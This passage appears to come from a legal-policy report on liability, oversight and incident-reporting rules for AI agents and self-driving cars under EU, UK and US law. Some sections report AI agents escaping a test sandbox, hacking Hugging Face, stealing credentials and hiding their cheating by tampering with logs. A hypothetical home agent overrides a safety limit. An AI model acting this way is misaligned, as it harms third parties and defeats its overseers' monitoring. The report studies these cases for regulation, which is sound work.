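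The hardest question is how to define the defect that must have been undiscoverable. The developer will point to the particular thing the agent did. The victim will reply that the defect is the tendency of agents to sometimes do harmful things that nobody expected, which everyone already knows about.

Courts faced a similar choice over infected blood under the 1985 directive. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew some bags carried the virus but, for part of the period, had no test to identify them. An English judge held that the defence is not available once the risk is known, even if nobody can detect the virus in a particular bag. Two years earlier, an Amsterdam court had accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV that no test could have detected.

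As with those bags of blood, developers know that some of an agent's runs will go wrong but not which ones. Under the English reasoning, they would have no defence for any kind of misbehaviour already on record. That seems the better view, because otherwise developers would have the best defence for the systems they understood least. It also fits the recital on unexpected behaviour. But a recital can't override an article, and the article contains no exception for systems that learn. Eversheds Sutherland describes the test as specific to the product and the defect in question, which favours the developer. If an agent failed in a new way, its manufacturer could probably still escape liability, and the courts would have to decide how new the failure must be, much as they did in *Hughes* and *Doughty*.

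Member states may exclude the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it generally, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany has an exception for genetic engineering. Under the old directive, Luxembourg also excluded it, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. States have until 9 December 2026 to tell the Commission, the EU's executive, which existing exclusions they are keeping. Any new exclusion must be limited to specific product types and justified by the public interest. A state could try to exclude the defence for AI agents, but none of the exclusions Reed Smith lists concerns AI.

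### A home agent that changed after an update

Suppose Aino buys a home agent in January 2027 to run her heating and hot water. In March the manufacturer sends an update meant to reduce electricity bills. The agent starts heating water at night, when power is cheap. One night it overrides the tank's temperature limit to store more heat, and in the morning the shower scalds her.

Aino can claim for personal injury, and the public is surely entitled to a shower that doesn't burn people. She asks for the update's test results and the agent's logs. If the court orders the manufacturer to disclose them and it refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the manufacturer discloses logs that even an expert can't interpret, she may need to show only that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can't argue that the agent was safe when she bought it, because the manufacturer's own update changed the agent.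 The same should apply if the agent changed by learning from her habits, as long as the manufacturer still controlled the software.

The manufacturer's remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered what the update would do. This would fail in Finland, where the law excludes it. The manufacturer could try it in Germany, but models that override limits to reach a goal are well documented, and a few nights of testing with a real tank might have revealed the problem.

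If Aino had bought the agent in 2025, the old rules would apply unless the update was a "substantial modification" that made it a new product. Where product-safety law sets no other threshold, an update qualifies only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or changes the hazard. Aino would therefore want to show that the change was unforeseen, which is normally the defendant's argument. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* suggests that any update may bring an older product under the new rules, but the directive's test is narrower.

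### A company whose servers were breached

Suppose another firm's AI agents break into a hosting company in Lyon, copy its private code and delete customer records, and the company spends €300,000 on repairs. The company has no claim under the directive, however defective the agents were.

Only natural persons can claim, so a company can't. The damage also falls outside the directive, which doesn't cover property used exclusively for work or data used even partly for work. It treats data leaks differently from the destruction of data, and it excludes purely financial loss, such as the cost of investigating a break-in. Castle Joinery's deleted records wouldn't be covered for the same reasons.

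The last of these limits can affect consumers too. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a firm selling an agent under its own brand will be liable if the agent injures people but not if it loses their money.

If the break-in happened during an internal test, as the one at Hugging Face did, the developer has another defence. It never placed the agents on the market, and a test run in California wouldn't count as putting them into service in the EU.

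A customer of the Lyon company might have a claim if the agents were a product on the market and had destroyed her only copies of family photographs. Her claim would cover the loss of the photographs but none of the company's costs.

The directive's stated aim is to protect individuals, and it excludes data used for work partly to avoid too many lawsuits. Companies can usually protect themselves with insurance or contracts. That is reasonable when the two companies do business together, but the Lyon company had no contract with the firm whose agents broke in, so it must rely on national law, which will often require proof of fault.

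### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a second directive in September 2022 for claims of that kind. It would have let companies as well as individuals claim for any damage that national law compensates. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Courts would also have presumed a link between the defendant's fault and the AI's behaviour if the claimant proved that the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent such damage, that the breach had probably influenced the AI's behaviour, and that this behaviour had caused the damage.

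If the staff running the Lyon agents had ignored an alert, the company would have had to prove that this was careless, but the court could then have presumed that the carelessness led to the break-in. Because an internal hacking test isn't one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove. For the same reason, the company probably couldn't have obtained disclosure, so the proposal would have done little to help with its biggest problem, finding out what the staff knew.

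The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud (2026) in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament on 22 October 2026 that the Commission had supported the proposal, but that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight, as Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Both explanations may well be true.

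In the same debate, the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has also said the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

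The Act may help prevent harm, but it doesn't compensate victims. Brando Benifei, one of its lead negotiators, told Jahangir's publication that fines can punish a company without paying the people it harmed. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that European businesses are not fully protected when big companies' experiments cause harm, which is the Lyon company's problem.

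Kokalari's side could fairly reply that the 2022 proposal would have been a poor remedy. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new liability act that also covers testing and development, which would help a company like the one in Lyon more. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Is AI a product in the United States?

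In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have traditionally applied it to tangible things. The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had been talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app for months, killed himself in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

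The ruling has limited authority. Conway made it before hearing any evidence, it doesn't bind other courts, and the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle. OpenAI is still arguing in the Tumbler Ridge cases that ChatGPT is a service. But Conway's distinction should help people harmed by agents, because an agent that deletes files or overheats a water tank isn't expressing an idea.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products, so victims would no longer have to argue that software is one. They could sue developers under federal law over bad design, missing warnings, broken promises about the product or an unreasonably dangerous system. A company that deployed a system could be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. Design claims would still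 broadly depend on whether the risks were foreseeable and whether a reasonable alternative existed. Like the AI Agent Accountability Act, the bill will lapse unless the present Congress passes it.

### How far the member states have got

Most EU governments were late in preparing for 9 December. In August Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no visible progress, including Spain and Portugal. An Eversheds Sutherland article published on 3 November counted two finished states. It listed Lithuania as still under way, although the Lithuanian parliament had adopted the law in June. Neither count includes Germany, which published its act on 27 October, so at least four of the 27 states had passed their laws by late November.

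The United Kingdom is no longer bound by EU directives and still uses a 1987 statute based on the old rules. Northern Ireland is an exception and must adopt the new rules, but it had reported no significant progress by September.

In a state that misses the deadline, a victim can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that isn't enough, the victim may be able to sue the government for being late.

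## Automated driving, where statute replaced the human driver

The EU's new liability rules cover software of every kind. For driving, legislators have gone further and written rules specifically for vehicles that operate with nobody watching them. Two British statutes set out in advance who pays when a self-driving car crashes and who is responsible for how it drove. In two American cases, courts and prosecutors handled such crashes under older rules.

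### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while Uber's software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber paid to sit at the wheel and take over if necessary, was looking down. Police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. When the software calculated that a collision was imminent, it held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid needless emergency stops. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software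 was driving, and some months earlier it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no court decided whether the company had been careless.

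The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position Vasquez was in a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its maker. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. People blamed the operators for not realising that a valve was stuck open, but the light on their control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

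Vasquez fits the description only in part. She could have braked, and watching the road was her whole job. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had made one person's attention the last protection against a fatal mistake. A criminal case was also much easier to build against her than against the company. A camera in the car had recorded her looking away, whereas Uber's failings came from decisions various people had made months earlier.

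### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which can steer and control speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

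McGee settled. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo then sued Tesla, arguing that the car was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a system to stop drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane.

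On 1 August 2025 a jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million and added punitive damages against Tesla:

$129 million × 33% ≈ $43 million

$43 million + $200 million in punitive damages = $243 million

According to the law firm WSHB, the verdict was the first in America to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn it in February 2026. Tesla's appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit is pending.

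Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the product was made. The business groups say in their brief that the claimants identified no car from 2019 that would have prevented the crash, and that McGee was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator. Cadillac had, however, sold a system with two of the three features at issue since 2017. It watched the driver's eyes with a camera and worked only on mapped motorways. That helps show that a safer design was feasible, but not that it would have saved Benavides Leon, because a driver pressing the accelerator can hit a parked car even without driver-assistance software. The claimants needed the jury to accept that McGee looked away because he trusted Autopilot, and he testified that he had expected the car to brake.

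Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the $200 million in punitive damages has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That reason is weak, because punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved. The business groups make a better argument, that the car met the industry standards of its day.

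Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March. It also reports that the arguments for the bill overlap with those the state attorney general's office has made to the appeal court.

Unlike Vasquez, the driver did not bear all the blame. But the victims waited more than six years for a verdict that may still be overturned, and nobody could have predicted how the jury would divide responsibility.

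### Britain's 2018 Act: the insurer pays first

Since the 1930s, Britain has required motorists to insure against injuring other people. The victim normally has to show that the driver was careless before the insurer must pay. If software was driving, there may have been no careless driver, and the victim would then have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent or the car defective.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim directly, whether or not anybody was at fault. The insurer must cover injuries and most damage to other people's property, but not damage to the car itself, and it pays less if the victim was partly to blame. It can exclude injuries to a policyholder who made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update that they should have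 known was critical to safety, but it must still pay other victims.

After paying the victim, the insurer can claim the money back from whoever is legally responsible for the accident, such as the manufacturer. That claim can raise the usual difficulties about foreseeability and defects, but the dispute is then between two companies with lawyers and engineers, and the victim doesn't have to wait for the result.

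### The 2024 Act: permission to drive

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers whether a self-driving car should be on the road and who is responsible for its driving. A car meets the Act's "self-driving test" if it can travel safely and legally while no person is controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. The transport minister assesses this for particular places and conditions, so a car could pass for motorways and fail for city streets. A car's authorisation must specify where it may drive itself and how the self-driving feature switches on and off.

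The minister can't authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The Act requires the statement to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the first draft, explains that this standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Some people had told the department that matching careful drivers was too low a standard for a machine, but it chose that standard because it found no agreed definition of a higher one and wanted to match planned international rules. The draft also describes how a self-driving car should behave, for example by obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and staying within the limits of its design.

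The draft has no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, because British trials will be too small to show whether a company has met one. The department cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Even that distance reveals little about deaths. Britain has about 1,600 road deaths a year over some 330 billion miles of driving, or roughly one for every 200 million miles. At that rate:

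56.7 million miles ÷ 200 million miles per death ≈ 0.3 deaths

A fleet no safer than average could therefore kill no one over the distance Waymo has driven. A regulator can find out much sooner whether a car detects cyclists and keeps a safe distance.

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. The company must be of good repute and financially sound, and a public register records its name. Dozens of suppliers may have contributed to the car, but the regulator always knows which company to approach. The scholars Fraser and Suzor wanted one body to have both knowledge and control, and this is probably the closest any statute has come to that.

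### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

Under the Act, the "user-in-charge" is the person who could take the controls of a car that is driving itself. This person commits no offence through the way the car drives, but she remains responsible for her own condition, so she can't be drunk, and for matters such as unpaid tolls. She loses her immunity for the car's driving if she deliberately interferes with its equipment to make it drive itself somewhere its authorisation doesn't cover.

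The immunity can also end when the car tells her to take over. Where the rules require a car to be able to make this demand, the minister must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that she can notice it and has enough time to respond, and that the car continues to drive safely in the meantime. The car must also cope safely if she never responds. Once the time runs out, she is responsible for the driving again, except for any offence that results from the car's failure to cope as the rules require.

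This addresses much of Elish's concern, because a company can no longer rely on a human who is supposed to step in at any instant. But the handover is still a weak point. If the minister allowed too little time to take over, people whose attention had drifted at 70 mph could again be blamed for a machine's mistake. The draft safety principles leave the handover to later rules.

Some authorised cars will not need anyone aboard who can drive. The Act allows the government to require a licensed operator to oversee those journeys and deal with any problems.

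### Duties and penalties after release

The regulator can order the company to hand over information and make its staff available for interviews. California, by contrast, says OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public documents. A company that gives false safety information, or fails to provide what the law requires, commits a crime unless it proves it took all reasonable precautions. If the missing information would have revealed a heightened danger, and that danger then kills or seriously injures someone, the maximum sentence is 14 years in prison.

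Bad driving itself leads to civil sanctions. After a single "traffic infraction" by the car, the regulator can fine the company, order it to change the software or compensate road users, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

To decide whether there was an infraction, the regulator asks whether a human in control of the car would have committed an offence by driving the same way, assuming nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind. So the regulator never has to ask what the software intended or what its engineers expected. This works because most driving offences don't depend on a state of mind. A driver who runs a red light is guilty even if she didn't see it, and courts judge careless driving by what a competent driver would have done.

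### One crash under both Acts

Suppose both Acts are fully in operation in 2029. Denise is in the driving seat of an authorised car on the M62, and the car is driving itself as its authorisation allows. It mistakes a strip of torn tyre for a solid object, swerves into the next lane and hits Callum's motorcycle. He breaks his pelvis.

Callum claims from Denise's insurer. He has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but he doesn't need to explain the swerve. The insurer pays him and then decides whether to pursue the manufacturer. A claim against the manufacturer might fail, for instance if nobody could have discovered the defect, and then the insurer would bear the loss.

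Denise is not criminally liable for the swerve. The regulator looks at the car's records and concludes that a human who swerved like that would have been guilty of careless driving. It fines the company and orders it to correct the software. If the fault looks dangerous, the regulator can also suspend the authorisation for every car of that type. If the company had hidden test results showing that its cars swerved at debris, it could face prosecution for the aggravated offence, because somebody was seriously hurt.

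If the car had told Denise to take over before the swerve, and she had slept through the warning until her time to respond ran out, she would no longer have the immunity automatically. Her lawyers would argue that the car had failed to deal safely with a person who didn't respond. Callum's claim would be more complicated too, because his lawyers would have to establish whether the car was still driving itself when it hit him.

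### How far the 2024 Act is in force

The 2018 Act is in force, but most of the 2024 Act still depends on regulations that the government hasn't made, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The part on permits for self-driving taxis and buses has applied since 15 May 2026, with a few exceptions. From 7 January 2027, companies may not advertise a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has approved it as such. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* noted in October that the safety principles still needed Parliament's approval, so the minister could not yet authorise any cars. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to put the whole 2024 Act into effect in 2027.

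Uber launched London's first robotaxi service with the British company Wayve on 3 September 2026, without using the new permits. As Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Transport for London licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene. The driver remains legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software is driving, and so is in much the same legal position as Vasquez was in Tempe eight years earlier.

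### Whether the scheme could work for AI agents

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper by the European think tank Interface, uses British driving law as a model for AI agents. It sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. Users would remain mostly liable at the lower levels, and developers would bear more of the liability at the higher levels because users have less control.

The principle is sensible, but the 2024 Act makes a single distinction, between cars that somebody must watch and cars that nobody has to, rather than using a sliding scale. The occupant gets immunity only after the minister has tested the car and a named company has accepted responsibility for it. The levels alone would provide neither the test nor the responsible company. They would also be hard to apply to somebody like Norwell's manager, who had no control over the individual deletions but alone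 decided what the agent could access.

Britain could write its scheme because driving has several features that a general-purpose agent's work mostly lacks. First, the task is bounded. The authorities can list the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself, and a car can only hit what is near it. A general-purpose agent might price oak in the morning and rewrite a database in the afternoon, and it can affect people on another continent.

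Driving also has a human standard, which examiners already test and a large body of traffic law supports. For an agent that does one recognised job, such as reading X-rays, a regulator could borrow the standard of that profession. But the careful and competent human is hard to identify for an agent that does a bit of everything, or for the agents in OpenAI's hacking test. The Act's way of avoiding questions about intent would fail here too. American hacking law generally requires intent, so a regulator who assumed that no state of mind could be proved would have to find that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had committed no infraction.

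The police record collisions, and a mile on a given road carries much the same risk from one day to the next. Anthropic's rate of break-ins came from a large set of similar tests. That rate is weak evidence of how the same model would behave when managing a warehouse, and most companies that deploy agents publish no such figures.

Motorists also already had to carry insurance, so Parliament could tell existing insurers to pay and leave them to recover the money. No general law requires the user or developer of an agent to be insured, although some scholars have proposed one. An insurer would find the risk hard to price without accident figures, and a single flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of businesses in the same week. (A fault in a car's software could also affect a whole fleet, but each crash would still injure only the people nearby.)

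These obstacles are smaller for an agent with one job. A regulator could test a home heating agent against known temperature limits, much as it would test a car. It could also authorise a storage agent to delete files only from accounts that belong entirely to its user, which would have saved Castle Joinery's records. Licensing the most advanced AI models, as some proposals would, is harder because customers buy a general-purpose agent partly so that they don't have to decide in advance what it will do.

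## Legal duties to keep humans in oversight and to report loss of control

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act lets a car drive itself only if it is safe with nobody watching. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires that people be able to watch and stop "high-risk" AI systems. California and New York let developers decide how much oversight to keep but require them to publish safety rules and report certain incidents. A regulator can enforce all of these duties without proving carelessness, and many of them before anybody gets hurt.

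### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants, judging who gets credit or controlling an electricity supply. It can also be high-risk if it helps to ensure the safety of a product that already falls under EU safety law (Annex I), such as a medical device or a lift. Norwell's storage agent and the agents in OpenAI's hacking test fit neither description.

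Article 14, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, begins with design. The developer must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
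- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

Suppose Norwell uses an agent to rank 600 applicants for warehouse jobs and gives a personnel officer two hours to check the ranking, which is twelve seconds per application. The software displays the reasons for its ranking, warns her about automation bias and has an override button, so its developer has arguably met the requirements of Article 14. But she still doesn't have time to do much except approve the list.

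*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft Act for putting little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. Article 26 of the final Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Giving an overseer twelve seconds to review each applicant is hard to call support, but the Act sets no minimum review time.

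Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the law may treat a second check as disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

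### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Most AI agents run on general-purpose models, for which the Act has separate rules. The strictest rules apply to the most capable models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

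The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Every signatory must analyse four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is broader than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* because it includes cases where regaining control would not be extremely costly.

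Signatories to the code must look for warning signs such as deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed, and consider how much human oversight the model will have in use. The code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so before release signatories must set their own and explain why the model stays below it.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The powers are only four months old, and it is still largely unknown how readily the Commission will use them.

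The rules may not have clearly covered the July intrusion. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release its research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test, is harder to exempt if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at a software platform may not qualify. The code is more demanding and calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, connected with a model.

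### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first state law specifically about the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stronger bill, SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers "frontier models", those that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, ten times the EU's figure. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects. One is the danger from models that the company uses internally, including the danger that they get around oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of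 Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

California's law doesn't set a standard for how safe a model has to be or how closely people must watch it, so a developer could write a vague framework and easily comply with it. But the law does close a gap in fraud claims. California's fraud claim against OpenAI depends on what the company promised, and a developer could avoid such a claim by promising nothing. The law requires large developers to make promises, and breaking them is a violation even if they misled nobody.

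An earlier version of the bill would also have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model in a critical incident, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. The enacted text has no such duty. The requirement was modest, and the disclosures would have helped anyone assessing human control.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty applies only to large ones.

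### Why the July intrusion fell outside the reporting duty

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face. That conclusion is clearly right for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident and debatable for the fourth.

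The first kind is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine what the model does), or their alteration or theft, if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI's agents took credentials, internal data and code, but hurt nobody.

The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things in that incident:

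- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The July agents' conduct fits the second description well and arguably the third, but the damage was far too small. Even if Hugging Face had lost the full $100 million that its chief executive asked OpenAI to provide in computing power, that would be a tenth of the threshold. (The word "foreseeable" is also back, so a developer could argue here, as in a negligence case, that nobody could have expected what its model did.)

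The third kind of incident is loss of control, which also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The statute doesn't define "loss of control", but the July incident wouldn't qualify under any definition because it caused no such harm.

The fourth kind does not require that anyone was harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion appears only in the fourth clause, so KQED overstates it in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to see whether agents could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The exclusion better fits an April episode, also described by KQED, in which a researcher gave Mythos,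 an Anthropic model then in development, the task of escaping from a sealed environment.

There is evidence that the agents used deception in July. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee that they spent days trying to hide their cheating, including by interfering with logs, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the program that scored the test, which is not a control or a monitor. It could add that agents looking for test answers don't show a greater risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. California might answer that hundreds of agents had just carried out a cyberattack without anyone at the company knowing, which is the conduct described in the state's definition of catastrophic risk. A court could accept either argument. California's attorney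 general based his November suit on much older laws, so the court may never decide the question in that case.

Legislators made the reporting duty this narrow on purpose. According to another analysis for the California Assembly, amendments limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thinks it is strong, that he needed a bill the governor would sign, and that the work isn't finished. The earlier veto makes his political reason easy to accept, but a law that mostly requires reports after someone has been killed or injured gives little warning of such harm.

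Employees can fill part of the gap. SB 53 protects those responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation, or about a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who worried in June about agents on a hidden message board would have needed reasonable cause to believe there was a violation or such a danger, and it would have been difficult to connect a message board with 50 deaths.

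### New York's deadlines, and what a report can achieve

Illinois and New York have also addressed the subject, Illinois in SB 315 and New York in the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The version that New York's legislature passed that June counted a model's autonomous behaviour as an incident if no user had asked for it and it clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. The July attack might well have qualified under that version. Hochul signed on condition that legislators bring the text closer to California's, so New York's final law has largely the same gap, although it gives developers less time to report and allows larger fines.

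| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| What developers must report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Largely the same incidents | Serious incidents, with cybersecurity breaches named in the code |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
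| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Shorter deadlines would have made little difference in July. OpenAI says it linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, and it told the public the next day. New York's rule would have allowed it until 23 July, the EU's code until 25 July and California's law until 4 August.

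A duty to report near misses might have made more difference. If OpenAI's staff had had to explain the warning signs of May and June to an outside authority, somebody might have asked why the test was still running. But such a duty would also produce many minor reports. OpenAI admitted to over 80 losses of control during testing, which suggests how many reports one company might file, and an understaffed office could easily miss the important one.

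Reports in California also reach few people. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year, starting in 2027. Secrecy makes sense because a detailed account of a break-in could help the next attacker. But a company running a similar test wouldn't learn from the report in time, and the law doesn't require the developer to tell the victim.

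Somebody also has to check whether the report is accurate. In an article summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI point out that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an incident like July's. They want Congress to create one modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Uber crash in Tempe. The new agency could compel documents and testimony, whereas METR and Redwood saw what OpenAI agreed to show them.

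SB 53 also doesn't let the state shut down a model. In July two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous model. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that the department could act in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer didn't intend. That definition doesn't require anyone to be injured, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But the order would have come too late, because Hugging Face had already stopped the attack when OpenAI identified the attackers.

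### Whether people can do the overseeing

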